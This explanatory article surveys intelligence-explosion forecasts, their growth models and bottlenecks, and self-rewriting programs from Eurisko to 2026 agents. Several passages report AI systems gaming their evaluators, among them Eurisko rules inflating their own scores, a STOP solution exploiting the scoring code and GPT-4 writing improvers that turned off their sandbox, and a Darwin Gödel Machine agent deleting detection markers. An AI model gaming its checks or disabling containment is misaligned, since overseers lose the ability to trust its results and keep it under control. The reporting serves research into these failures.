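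Enough speed would still matter enormously. Chalmers imagines a being that does in one second what hundreds of geniuses did in the five years of the Manhattan Project, which makes it about 160 million times as fast as they were together. He thinks it would be at least as far above us as we are above dogs, even if its ideas were no better than the geniuses' ideas. Anyone who still wouldn't call it superintelligent is disagreeing about what the word means.

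One way to sort the disputes is to drop the word "intelligence" and go back to the time a system takes to halve the compute needed for a given result. This removes the arguments about whether speed counts and whether the models of 2026 have reached the human level. Thorstad can still object that each halving will be harder to find than the last. Hanson's objection also remains, because it is still an open question whether one team could find the halvings much faster than everyone else.

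Chiang's and Chollet's objections combine a point about definitions with questions of fact. If "intelligence" includes a mind's tools and culture, then by definition an isolated mind can't have much of it. Whether the search for better methods has to move at the speed of the outside world is a question of fact, and the answer may differ between software that a computer can test in minutes and chips that take years to bring into production. Chiang's point that an intelligent system may not know how to build a better one doesn't depend on how intelligence is defined either, but researchers can test it for particular systems by letting them try.

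### What AI researchers think

Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, invited 182 researchers to discuss these scenarios and interviewed the 25 who agreed. The interviews took place in August and September 2025 and lasted 40 to 60 minutes each. Seven participants worked at leading AI companies and four had previously worked at one. Nine were academics, including five doctoral students, and the rest came from other companies and nonprofits. The interviewers found them through papers on self-improvement, workshops at machine-learning conferences, and personal recommendations, and also asked to be referred to people who might disagree.

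Only two of the 25 interviewees clearly dismissed the idea that AI could improve itself recursively, and 20 named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Most described a similar path, from coding assistants to systems that carry out whole research projects. They disagreed about what would happen after that, and in 16 interviews they raised technical doubts about explosive growth.

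The clearest split was between companies and universities. Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automated AI research through steady improvements, while academics more often expected major obstacles that would require new ideas. Participants gave several reasons for the difference. People at the companies said they had seen earlier objections fail one after another. One academic said that raising the subject in a university could get you "derided for being a bit of a crackpot", while more sceptical participants pointed out that companies have investors to impress. Participants also said that people who already believe in rapid progress tend to leave academia for the companies, which probably explains some of the gap.

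The sample is too small and too selective to show what AI researchers in general believe. Fewer than one in seven of those invited took part, and people who dismiss the subject had little reason to spend an hour discussing it. Only one author identified the themes, and the AI model Claude sorted participants' positions for the charts. The interviewers also described an intelligence explosion as "exponential growth in AI capabilities", which covers very different expectations. As Thorstad points out, growth of 2 percent a year is also exponential, and takes almost 350 years to produce a thousandfold increase.

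The interviews are more useful for the reasons people gave. Eleven participants mentioned compute as a possible limit and five mentioned data. Fifteen distinguished having research ideas from carrying them out, and often expected having ideas to be harder to automate. A doctoral student told Field and colleagues that most research ideas are mediocre and a few matter enormously, and that even experts with decades of experience struggle to tell them apart. Two participants thought judging ideas was the real bottleneck, because AI systems can easily produce many of them.

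## What decides whether self-improvement speeds up or dies out?

Each improvement makes a self-improving system a better researcher, but it also uses up one of the easier discoveries. Whether progress speeds up depends on which effect is stronger. Many recent forecasts of an intelligence explosion express this with one equation:

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = kA^r$$

Here A is the system's capability, dA/dt is how fast it is rising, and k sets the general pace. The returns exponent, r, measures how much present capability helps with further improvement. If r is 0, it doesn't help, and A rises by the same amount every year. If r is 1, a system twice as capable improves twice as fast.

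### Three values of the exponent

Suppose that k is 1 and A starts at 1. The time needed for a small gain is the size of the gain divided by the current speed, A<sup>r</sup>. Adding up these times gives the total time t needed to reach any level A:

$$t = 2(\sqrt{A}-1)\ \text{ if } r=0.5 \qquad t=\ln A\ \text{ if } r=1 \qquad t = 2\left(1-\frac{1}{\sqrt{A}}\right)\ \text{ if } r=1.5$$

With an exponent of 1.5, t never exceeds 2, however large A becomes. Solving the formulas for A gives its level at any time t.

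| Time | r = 0.5 | r = 1 | r = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2.3 | 2.7 | 4 |
| 1.9 | 3.8 | 6.7 | 400 |
| 1.99 | 4.0 | 7.3 | 40,000 |
| 2 | 4 | 7.4 | infinite |

Whether self-improvement speeds up or dies out depends on how the time per doubling changes. When r is 1, every doubling takes the same time. When r is 0.5, each takes 41 percent longer than the one before, so progress slows but never stops. When r is 1.5, each takes 29 percent less time than the one before, and infinitely many doublings fit into 2 units of time.

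An exponent slightly above 1 is hard to distinguish from 1 early on. If r is 1.1, A is 8.2 at time 1.9, not much more than the 6.7 of exponential growth, but A still reaches infinity at time 10.

### What infinity means in a model

Nobody expects a real quantity to become infinite this way. The 1960 population model that predicted infinitely many people by 2026 used the same type of equation, and the prediction meant that some assumption had to fail before then. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, isn't sure that anyone in the field believes AI capability will go to infinity in finite time. Forecasters use such an equation because it might fit part of the growth in capability better than an exponential does.

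That part could still cover an enormous rise. If r is 1.5 and the equation stops working when A reaches a million, at time 1.998, the equation would have described a millionfold gain over almost the whole period.

A system could stop improving for many reasons. It might run out of useful training data, or reach the limit of what neural networks can do when another design could go further. The process could therefore end far below the limits of intelligence itself, although Ord points out that writers on recursive self-improvement often assume it would end only there. Two intelligence explosions that started from different systems could also end at different levels.

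### Research that supplies its own researchers

Forecasters usually get r from a model of economic growth that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995:

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = \delta L^{\lambda} A^{1-\beta}$$

In the version for AI, A is algorithmic efficiency, L is the amount of research labour and δ is a constant. Lambda (λ) accounts for researchers repeating one another's work. If it is 0.6, twice as many researchers get only about 1.5 times as much done. Beta (β) measures how fast good ideas run out. If it is 0.5, a fixed team's yearly percentage gain falls by 29 percent every time efficiency doubles.

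With a fixed number of researchers, any β above 0 makes progress slower than exponential. Jones suggested that technology kept growing exponentially because the population did too.

AI could change this, because more efficient algorithms let the same chips run more AI researchers. If AI systems do all the research, labour equals compute times efficiency, or L = CA. Replacing L in Jones's equation gives

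$$\frac{dA}{dt} = \delta C^{\lambda} A^{1+\lambda-\beta}$$

If compute, C, stays constant, this reduces to the first equation with r = 1 + λ − β. Growth goes to infinity if λ is greater than β, is exponential if they are equal, and slows down if λ is smaller. With the figures above, r is 1.1. Each doubling of efficiency adds slightly more labour than the harder problems require, so the growth rate rises by 7 percent.

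Several authors use the letter r for a different quantity, λ divided by β. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) estimates r as the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research inputs. This is roughly the number of times efficiency doubles when research inputs double once. Growth speeds up when either quantity is above 1, but their values usually differ. For example, a λ of 0.6 and a β of 0.5 give an exponent of 1.1 and a ratio of 1.2.

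### What researchers have estimated

Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) collected estimates of the ratio in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*. The research group Epoch AI got values between 0.8 and 3.5 for several areas of AI. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) made adjustments, including one for progress other than efficiency gains, and settled on 1.2, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6. If λ is 0.6, the two ends of that range lead to very different futures.

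| Ratio (λ/β) | Returns exponent | Time for each doubling, compared with the one before |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.1 | 87 percent longer |
| 1.2 | 1.1 | 7 percent shorter |
| 3.6 | 1.43 | 26 percent shorter |

Davidson and Houlden estimated a 60 percent chance that a software intelligence explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into one year. That doesn't require a ratio far above 1, because automating research would speed up progress immediately, and several years' worth could arrive before the speed-up faded.

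Estimates of the ratio vary partly because researchers disagree about how fast algorithms are improving. Ho and colleagues, using data from 2012 to 2023, found that the pretraining compute needed for a given capability fell about threefold a year. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates that training compute falls about sixfold a year. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), which covers models released from 2023 to 2025, estimates that the compute later models needed to catch up with earlier ones fell 16- to 60-fold a year. The compute needed halves about every eight months at the slowest of these rates and about every two months at the fastest.

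A reader's reply to *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress* attributes most of the highest figures to two models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3. Their developers had used a lot of compute to make up for inefficient methods, so the models were unusually easy to catch up with. According to the reply, leaving them out would bring the result close to earlier results. The relevant rate for recursive self-improvement is how fast the best methods improve, so the lower figures are probably a better guide.

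A fast rate doesn't by itself put the ratio above 1, because research inputs have been growing quickly too. Sixfold growth in a year is about 2.6 doublings. The ratio would be 1.3 if research inputs grew fourfold (two doublings) that year, and 0.9 if they grew eightfold (three doublings).

Another possible bias comes from methods that work better with more compute. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* gives the transformer as an example, since its advantage over older networks grows with scale. Companies have been making their training runs larger, so these methods look more valuable than they would with a fixed number of chips.

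Davidson illustrates the bias with invented numbers. A company trains one model with 10<sup>25</sup> operations and, a year later, uses new methods to train a better one with 3 × 10<sup>25</sup>. The old methods would have needed 10<sup>26</sup> operations to match the better model, so efficiency seems to have risen 3.3-fold. The company then uses the new methods to train a model with only 10<sup>25</sup> operations. The old methods would need 2.5 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations to match this smaller model, so the gain at constant compute is only 2.5-fold.

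Davidson expects this effect to be small in practice, but even a small correction matters when the central estimate is so close to the threshold. In the invented example, the correction lowers the growth rate of efficiency by about a quarter, which would turn a ratio of 1.2 into 0.9.

### Faster than exponential but never infinite

In the equation dA/dt = kA<sup>r</sup>, growth either stays at or below an exponential or goes to infinity in finite time. Ord shows that this is a peculiarity of using a power of A. If the speed of improvement is any function f(A), the time needed to get from the starting level to infinity is

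$$t^* = \int_{A_0}^{\infty} \frac{dA}{f(A)}$$

Capability becomes infinite in finite time only if this total is finite and f(A) stays above zero. Ord calls the first requirement the blow-up condition.

The number of AI researchers can eventually overtake every exponential and still be finite at every moment. Suppose there are A researchers, and they learn a little from one another, so each one's contribution grows with the logarithm of A. Then A grows at a rate of A log A. Starting from 2, it reaches 2<sup>10</sup> at time 2.3, 2<sup>100</sup> at 4.6 and 2<sup>1000</sup> at 6.9.

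Such cases are rare among smooth equations, and a little duplicated effort would remove this one. But they show that a process with a rising growth rate needn't become infinite in a finite time. If capability grew by 10 percent one month, 20 percent the next and 30 percent the month after, and the pattern continued, it would eventually grow faster than any exponential but never become infinite.

The blow-up condition also depends on the whole path of returns. Returns can be above 1 for a while and then fall, or start below 1 and rise later. A laboratory that measured strong returns over two years would have some evidence of an explosion, but it could confirm one only by assuming that returns would stay strong at levels nobody had reached.

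### How long each round takes

Equations that model growth as continuous assume that a system benefits from each gain immediately. In practice, developers have to train, test and deploy the next model before it can help with research. Ord calls the length of this cycle the generation time, and argues that it determines whether growth could ever become infinite.

Suppose A starts at 1 and improves at a rate of A squared per year. If it grows continuously, it reaches infinity after one year. If the gains instead arrive in yearly rounds, A goes from 1 to 2, then 6, 42 and 1,806, and passes three million in the fifth year. But A can't become infinite while the rounds have a fixed length, because only finitely many rounds happen before any date and each adds a finite amount.

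For capability to reach infinity in a finite time, the rounds of improvement have to get shorter quickly enough. Suppose each round doubles capability, and the first takes 12 months, the second 6, the third 3 and so on. Infinitely many rounds would take 24 months in total. This is the pattern of Yudkowsky's speed explosion, which the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff had already described in 1985.

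Now suppose that no round can take less than 3 months, perhaps because training a large model takes that long.

| Months since the start | Rounds keep halving | Rounds can't go below 3 months |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 2 | 2 |
| 18 | 4 | 4 |
| 21 | 8 | 8 |
| 24 | infinite | 16 |
| 36 | – | 256 |
| 60 | – | 65,536 |

The two columns are identical for 21 months. After that, the floor prevents an explosion by limiting growth to a steady doubling every three months, or sixteenfold a year.

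The size of each round's gain hardly matters to whether capability reaches infinity in a finite time. In the halving example, capability would still reach infinity by month 24 if each round added only 1, because infinitely many rounds would take place by then. If the nth round instead took 12/n months (12, 6, 4, 3, 2.4 and so on), capability would not reach infinity in any finite time, even if each gain were astronomically larger than the last. These rounds also shrink towards zero, but their total length grows without limit, and the first thousand take about seven and a half years.

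Ord thinks there is very likely a limit to how short each round of self-improvement can get. A program can redesign the software around a model in seconds, but that is only a small part of AI research, and the gains would soon run out if the model stayed the same. Designing a better way to train models takes months, and replacing the machines that print the most advanced chips takes decades. Ord therefore expects that an explosion might begin with growth rates that climb as AI takes over the research, continue as fast exponential growth once the rounds can't get any shorter, and level off as capability nears its ceiling.

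The process could still be fast. If automation only made everything ten times as fast, each year would bring a decade of progress, but the curve of progress would keep the same shape.

A company or government can also deliberately set a minimum length for each round. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* reports that Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for research that makes later models more capable, and wants Congress to require every frontier laboratory to wait 60 to 90 days. If a 90-day wait were added to each 3-month round, doubling would take six months instead of three, and growth would fall from sixteenfold to fourfold a year. The real effect would probably be smaller, because laboratories could keep using their previous model during the wait. The blog also objects that nobody outside Anthropic can check whether it keeps to its 14 days.

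### More researchers or better ones

When algorithmic efficiency rises a thousandfold in these models, the same chips can run a thousand times as many AI researchers, but each is no better than before. Ord calls this a labour explosion rather than an intelligence explosion. In Bostrom's terms, it leads to collective superintelligence but not necessarily to superintelligence of higher quality.

Ord treats the result as something of a lower bound, since the AI systems could also work on making themselves more intelligent whenever that helped more. This is reasonable as long as λ stays the same. But a very large number of copies might all overlook the same good idea. Two of the researchers whom Field and colleagues interviewed thought that the main bottleneck is judging ideas. If so, each added copy with the same poor judgement would contribute less than the one before, and λ would fall as the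 number of copies grew.

A could stand for intelligence instead, but then the choice of scale becomes a problem again. Ord adds that taking a logarithm can't make an infinite quantity finite, so researchers who disagree about whether to use a scale or its logarithm can still agree on whether growth is heading for infinity.

Two scales for the same ability will sometimes give different pictures of its progress if one scale has a maximum. Suppose a system's success rate on some kind of task rises from 90 to 99 to 99.9 percent. The average number of tasks per failure rises from 10 to 100 to 1,000. At a success rate of 100 percent, that number becomes infinite, although the system has only stopped making mistakes on those tasks.

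Ord thinks the same could happen with time horizon, a popular measure from METR, an organisation that tests AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long the task takes people. A model with an infinite time horizon would perform perfectly on the kinds of task in the test, but could still be bad at learning new skills or having original ideas.

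Whether progress appears to be accelerating can also depend on the measure. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that METR found OpenAI's pretraining loss, which is closely related to perplexity, had been falling four to ten times as fast since early 2026 as before. Progress on an index that combines many benchmarks did not speed up as much.

### Software, chips and factories

The equations so far hold the number of chips constant, but AI could also help produce more and better chips. Davidson and colleagues distinguish three feedback loops. For each loop, they estimate how likely it is to produce accelerating progress by itself once AI has taken over the work, and how much it could increase effective compute before reaching physical limits.

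| Loop | What AI improves | Main delay | Chance of acceleration | Possible increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Training methods, data and other programs | About 3 months to train a new model | 50 percent | 10<sup>12</sup> times |
| Chip technology | The quality of chips | Many months to produce a stock of new chips | 65 percent | 10<sup>6</sup> times |
| Chip production | The number of chips, using robots to build and run factories | Years to build factories | 80 percent | 10<sup>5</sup> times |

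They put the chance of acceleration at 75 percent for software and chip technology together, and 90 percent for all three. These figures are rough judgements and leave out human obstacles such as regulation and war.

The slowest loop is the most likely to accelerate because building more factories depends less on finding new ideas. If robots can build every part of a chip factory, including more robots, then twice as many robots can build twice as much. That gives a ratio of 1, and any improvement in the robots raises it. Scarce raw materials would lower it, though Davidson and colleagues say that innovation has more than made up for scarcity in the past.

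Historical data suggest that doubling all the inputs to chip research yielded about five doublings in computing power per dollar. The figure for AI would be lower, because those inputs include equipment as well as thinking, and because chips are nearing physical limits.

So even if the software loop fails to accelerate, an explosion could still follow later. In one scenario that Davidson and colleagues find plausible, progress starts at about the pace of 2020 to 2024, limited by how long factories take to build, and becomes extremely fast only after robots have expanded the whole industry. In another, software improves about a thousandfold, and then progress slows until better chips arrive.

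The economists Trammell and Korinek find in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (2023) that machines able to reproduce themselves would raise economic growth dramatically even without automated research, while automated research alone might not. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (2026), Davidson, Halperin and colleagues model research in several industries at once, where some of the extra output pays for more research. In a simple simulation, full automation of software research and 5 percent automation elsewhere led to infinite growth within six years. Like the other infinities, this result shows how strong the feedback is under the model's assumptions and doesn't forecast when explosive growth would happen.

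### Whether a shortage of chips would stop the software loop

AI researchers need chips to run experiments as well as to think. If a laboratory had a thousand times as many researchers but no more chips, most of them might spend their time waiting to test their ideas. That could stop the software loop even if good ideas were plentiful.

How serious the problem is depends on how well extra thinking can make up for missing experiments. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If thinking (L) and compute for experiments (C) are equally important, a standard formula for the amount of research is

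$$R = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}L^{\rho} + \tfrac{1}{2}C^{\rho}\right)^{1/\rho}, \qquad \rho = 1 - \frac{1}{\sigma}$$

The table shows how many times more research gets done when thinking increases but compute doesn't. When σ is exactly 1, the formula becomes the square root of L times C.

| Increase in thinking | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 1.8 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 1,000 times | 2.0 | 32 | 270 |
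| 1,000,000 times | 2.0 | 1,000 | 250,000 |

With an elasticity of 0.5, no amount of thinking can more than double the research. The extra labour from efficiency gains then stops mattering, and the returns exponent falls to 1 − β, which is below 1. With an elasticity of 1, extra thinking always helps but counts for less. In this example, the effect of λ halves, so an exponent of 1.1 would become 0.8. Davidson and Houlden's estimate of 1.2 already refers to thinking alone, so it shouldn't be reduced in this way. But no constant ratio could hold for long if the elasticity were well below 1.

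Economic estimates based on AI companies' spending on staff and compute fall on both sides of 1, depending on how one counts experiments. If researchers can learn what they need from models of a fixed capability, better algorithms reduce the compute needed to train those models, so the same chips can run more experiments and compute need not become a bottleneck. If useful experiments have to be nearly as large as the biggest training runs, better algorithms make each experiment more informative but don't increase the number a laboratory can run.

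Methods that work better at larger scale support the second assumption, because a small trial can make them look useless. In Davidson's hypothetical example, one method improves efficiency by only 10 percent in a small run but fourfold in a run a hundred thousand times larger. Researchers can sometimes avoid this problem by running trials at several small sizes and extrapolating, which takes far less compute than a full-size test. The elasticity would depend heavily on how often that works.

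Some models assume that algorithms can't improve without more compute, which rules out an explosion from software alone. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), who use such a model in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, point out that compute and METR's time horizon both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025, as their model would predict. But many other things also grew over those years, including the number of researchers, so the two trends can't show how much progress there would have been with a fixed supply of chips.

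According to 机器之心, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), wrote in December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that better algorithms had driven most of the recent growth in capability, and that a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations in one training run. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 were trained with fewer. *My picture of the present in AI* similarly attributes perhaps 60 or 80 percent of AI progress to algorithms.

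This is strong evidence against one form of the compute argument, that every better model needs a larger training run. It also affects the estimate that software could improve by a factor of 10<sup>12</sup>. Davidson and colleagues assumed that the first AI as good as the best humans would take 10<sup>29</sup> operations to train, about 10<sup>5</sup> times as many as a human brain uses to learn. They also assumed that software could match the brain's efficiency and then improve by another factor of 10<sup>7</sup>. If developers reach the level of the best humans with 10<sup>26</sup> operations instead, they will already have used up a factor of 10<sup>3</sup> of that improvement, leaving a factor of 10<sup>9</sup>.

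Kaplan still called compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because laboratories need it for experiments, artificial training data and reinforcement learning. Anthropic's spending fits that description. Világgazdaság's *Fordulóponthoz érkezett a mesterséges intelligencia?* (2026) reports that the company spent $8.9 billion on computing in the first half of 2026, only 27 percent of which went on serving paying customers. The rest went on research, training, free users and other purposes, so the figure doesn't show how much the experiments cost.

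Algorithms therefore improved quickly while companies were buying many more chips, and Kaplan's figures can't separate the two. A direct test would give some research teams many more AI workers without more compute, and measure how much faster they found improvements. METR examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research in late 2026 and reported no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. But Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so outsiders can't tell how METR tested for a shortage of compute.

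## What have programs that rewrite themselves achieved?

Measuring the returns exponent for a whole laboratory is difficult because its people, chips and ideas all change at once. Programs that rewrite themselves, which researchers have built since the 1970s, are a simpler case because one can usually list what each program could change and what its designers kept fixed. Most of these programs got better at their tasks. An intelligence explosion would also require them to get better at finding improvements, which is much harder to show.

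### Eurisko

In the mid-1970s Douglas Lenat, then a graduate student at Stanford, wrote AM, a program that explored elementary mathematics using about 250 rules of thumb. It started with ideas about sets, reached multiplication and prime numbers, and then stopped finding anything interesting. Lenat thought this was because AM could invent new concepts but not new rules for exploring them.

Lenat's next program, Eurisko, stored its rules in the same form as its concepts, so a rule could edit other rules or itself. Each rule had a score that rose when the rule led to something valuable. In 1981 Lenat used Eurisko to design a fleet for a national championship of the war game *Traveller*, and the fleet won. A new fleet won in 1982, after the organisers changed the championship's rules. But Lenat went through the results between the program's overnight runs and threw out the bad ideas, and he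 gave himself about 60 percent of the credit.

Eurisko also produced rules that cheated. One searched for valuable new discoveries and raised its own score by adding its name to the list of rules responsible for them. Lenat had to put part of the program where no rule could edit it.

In 1984 Lenat and John Seely Brown explained why progress had slowed. AM represented mathematical ideas as very short programs in the language Lisp, and a small change to one often produced another meaningful idea. Rules of thumb took far more code, so a small change usually produced nonsense. Lenat had made Eurisko work by inventing a more compact vocabulary for rules, but a person had to supply new vocabulary for each new subject. Lenat decided that such programs needed far more knowledge of the world, and started Cyc, a project to enter common-sense knowledge by hand.

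### Proving that a change helps

Eurisko tried out changes to see whether they worked. In 2003 Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a stricter rule with the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that can rewrite any part of itself, but only after proving that the rewrite will help. It starts with some code for its task, a score to maximise, and axioms that describe its hardware, its own code and what it knows of its surroundings. Part of the machine searches for a proof that

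$$\text{expected score if it switches now} > \text{expected score if it keeps searching}$$

The right-hand side includes every rewrite the machine might find later. A proof therefore shows that switching now beats waiting for something better, provided the axioms are correct. Such a machine would avoid the problem of Lem's Golem, which couldn't tell whether a change was an improvement until it was complete.

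Such proofs are rarely available in practice. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding a testing tool to a programming agent. The tool may help one model and hinder another, depending on their training. Proving that it helps would require proving how a network with billions of weights will behave on tasks nobody has written yet.

Even if proofs were easy to find, a second difficulty would remain, which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff named the Löbian obstacle in 2013. Suppose a machine reasons with a set of axioms T and acts only when it can prove in T that the action is safe. It designs a faster successor that follows the same rule with the same axioms. The machine could try to approve the successor by arguing that the successor will act only on what T proves, and that whatever T proves is true.

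T can't prove the last part of that argument. Since "1 = 2" is false, the claim "if T proves that 1 = 2, then 1 = 2" amounts to saying that T never proves that 1 = 2, which means that T is consistent. Gödel showed that no consistent system that includes arithmetic can prove its own consistency. Löb's theorem, from 1955, shows more generally that T can prove "if T proves S, then S is true" only for statements S that it can already prove. So before the machine could approve its successor, it would have to prove separately that each of the successor's future actions was safe, which would require doing the successor's reasoning itself.

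The machine could give its successor weaker axioms, which it can prove sound, but then the axioms would get weaker with each generation. The obstacle doesn't affect a rewrite that leaves the proof system unchanged, such as a faster way to sort a list. It also doesn't affect a system that accepts good evidence instead of proof, as human engineers do.

### An improver that improves itself

Language models can propose rewrites that usually make sense as code. This removed the difficulty that had slowed Eurisko and made it practical to go back to testing changes. In 2023 Eric Zelikman and colleagues built the Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP). It starts with an "improver", a short program that takes another program and a way of scoring it, prompts a language model for several better versions, and returns the one with the highest score. The researchers then gave the improver its own code to improve,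 and scored each new improver by how well it improved programs for a set of other tasks.

STOP, using GPT-4, found improvers that searched in more elaborate ways, including with genetic algorithms, which combine parts of successful solutions. The model's weights and the scoring stayed the same. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026), a survey of how researchers test such systems, notes that the self-improved improver helped with GPT-4 but not with GPT-3.5 or Mixtral, another language model. This fits von Neumann's idea that a machine has to be above some critical size before it can build something better.

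STOP exploited its scoring too. One solution got an accuracy of more than 1,000 percent by returning its answers in a shape the scoring code couldn't handle. GPT-4 also occasionally wrote improvers that turned off the sandbox, the restricted environment meant to contain them.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The Darwin Gödel Machine replaces Schmidhuber's proofs with programming tests. It starts with one agent, which consists of a language model and some surrounding code that lets the model run commands and edit files. Each round then has four steps:

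1. The system picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents, favouring those with high scores and few offspring.
2. The parent reads the records of its own attempts at the test and proposes a new feature.
3. The parent adds this feature to a copy of its own code.
4. The new agent takes the test, and joins the archive if it can still edit code.

The model was a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet whose weights never changed. The researchers also kept the test and the rules for choosing parents the same throughout. After 80 rounds, which took about two weeks, the best agent solved 50 percent of the tasks on SWE-bench, a test made of real problems from open-source software, compared with 20 percent for the first agent. It had gained more precise editing tools, and it made several attempts at a task and picked the best.

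Some of that gain could be luck, because the same tasks were used to select which agents would be modified further. Results on a second test, Polyglot, suggest how much. The best agent scored 38 percent on the 50 tasks used during the run, up from 14 percent, but only 30.7 percent on the full test, up from 14.2 percent. The improvement was still large, and it carried over to other models. When Zhang, Hu and colleagues ran Claude 3.7 Sonnet in the original code, it solved 19 percent of SWE-bench tasks, compared with 59.5 percent in the evolved code.

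The researchers ran two controls. In one, the original agent did all the editing, even after newer agents had improved. Scores rose at first and then levelled off. In the other, the system had no archive and always built on its latest version, so one bad edit made later progress harder. The full system beat both. The archive proved useful in the main SWE-bench run, where two of the best agent's ancestors scored lower than their parents.

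In a side experiment, the researchers tried to stop agents from falsely claiming to have used tools. One agent got a perfect score by removing the markers that the scoring code used to detect these claims.

The design assumes that an agent that is better at the test is also better at improving agents, since both involve programming. This isn't always true. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine as a later system in the same line. The machine's developers had found that an agent's own score can be a poor predictor of how well its descendants do, so the system guides its search by the performance of all an agent's descendants.

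### AlphaEvolve

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, improves other programs rather than itself, and its search procedure stays mostly as its designers wrote it. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes the system as keeping a population of programs. A language model alters some of the better ones, and an evaluator, usually written by the user, scores the results.

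Alexander Novikov and colleagues at DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The previous record of 49 came from a method published in 1969. AlphaEvolve also sped up a calculation used to train Gemini, the family of models it uses to propose changes, and this cut Gemini's training time by 1 percent.

The saving at Gemini is a case of an AI system speeding up work on its own successor, but the effect is small. Halving the training time would take 69 such savings in a row. People also chose the target and approved the change.

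AlphaEvolve depends heavily on its evaluator. The mathematician Terence Tao, who has used it on dozens of problems, wrote that it was extremely good at finding flaws to exploit in the scoring code, such as overly loose tolerances for approximate answers. According to *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), experts spent months working out which constraints and scores would steer AlphaEvolve towards valid solutions.

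### The systems of 2026

Jenny Zhang led the work on both the Darwin Gödel Machine and its main successor, described in *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026). The researchers point out that an agent that got better at writing poetry would not become better at editing its own code. They therefore put the part that does the task and the part that makes improvements into one program, and let the system edit both. The model, the tests and the method of choosing parents stayed fixed.

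A hyperagent, which can edit the part of itself that makes improvements, learned to predict which papers AI conferences would accept. Its score on new papers rose from 0 to 71 percent, while a version that couldn't edit its improver stayed at 0. These scores overstate the gain, because the first agent scored 0 for giving its answers in the wrong format. More interestingly, the improver had given itself a memory and a record of which changes had worked.

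*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) applied self-rewriting to an agent that does AI research. The system, AIDE², tested 99 rewrites of the agent's code in eight days and accepted seven. The agent's score rose from 0.703 to 0.778, higher than the 0.749 scored by an agent that the company's engineers had developed over two years.

The number of accepted rewrites is weak evidence of improvement by itself. Chen and colleagues calculated that a loop that tested 99 useless changes would accept about four by luck, if the errors in the scores were independent. Two more runs of AIDE² accepted two and four rewrites, so the average over all three runs was 4.3. Better evidence comes from four outside tests, including one on weather forecasting, that played no part in choosing the rewrites. The final agent matched or beat the engineers' agent on all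 four.

The final agent also cheated less. When writing faster code for graphics chips, the first agent produced code that scored well on its own but failed to deliver the same benefit in a real training program in 55 percent of cases, compared with 32 percent for the final agent.

In this run, however, all the rewrites came from the engineers' agent, which ran on a more capable model, rather than from the improved agents. There was also no sign of acceleration, as the seven improvements came at steps 2, 6, 28, 39, 47, 63 and 85.

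*A-Evolve-Training* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2026) changes how a model is trained. Over several weeks and without human help, a team of eight AI agents trained a model with 30 billion weights to solve logic puzzles. The agents chose the training data, ran the training and reported their results, and another agent then decided what to try in the next round. Each round restarted from the same software, which people had checked in advance.

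| Round | Score on the agents' own test | Score on the public leaderboard |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| 3 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| 4 | 0.89 | 0.86 |

The final score put the model eighth out of about 4,000 entries, just behind the best human submission, at 0.87. In round 3 the agents raised the score on their own test, mainly by training on one kind of puzzle, but the leaderboard score hardly moved. The system detected the gap and stopped optimizing for its own test. This is encouraging, because Eurisko needed Lenat to deal with a similar problem. But the system could detect the gap only because the agents could see the leaderboard, so the leaderboard score isn't a fully independent check.

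Progress on the leaderboard slowed. The four rounds removed 10, 11, 6 and 7 percent of the remaining errors. The loop also wasn't recursive in the sense that matters for an intelligence explosion, because the model it trained solved puzzles and did not help with the research.

### How much still depends on people

The five-level scale that researchers in China proposed in September 2026 ends with systems that improve the process of improvement itself. *Compile Once, Run Cheap* (2026), a study of robot skills, places its own system at the first three levels. As systems move up the scale, they increasingly find their own weaknesses and decide what to do about them, Live Science explains. Kayla Blomquist, an AI researcher at Oxford, told the magazine that because humans hand over this work gradually, there may never be an obvious last model built by humans.

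The scale describes what a system does for itself but gives little indication of how well it does it. A hyperagent edits its own improvement process, the kind of activity that defines the top level, but its edits could make that process worse.

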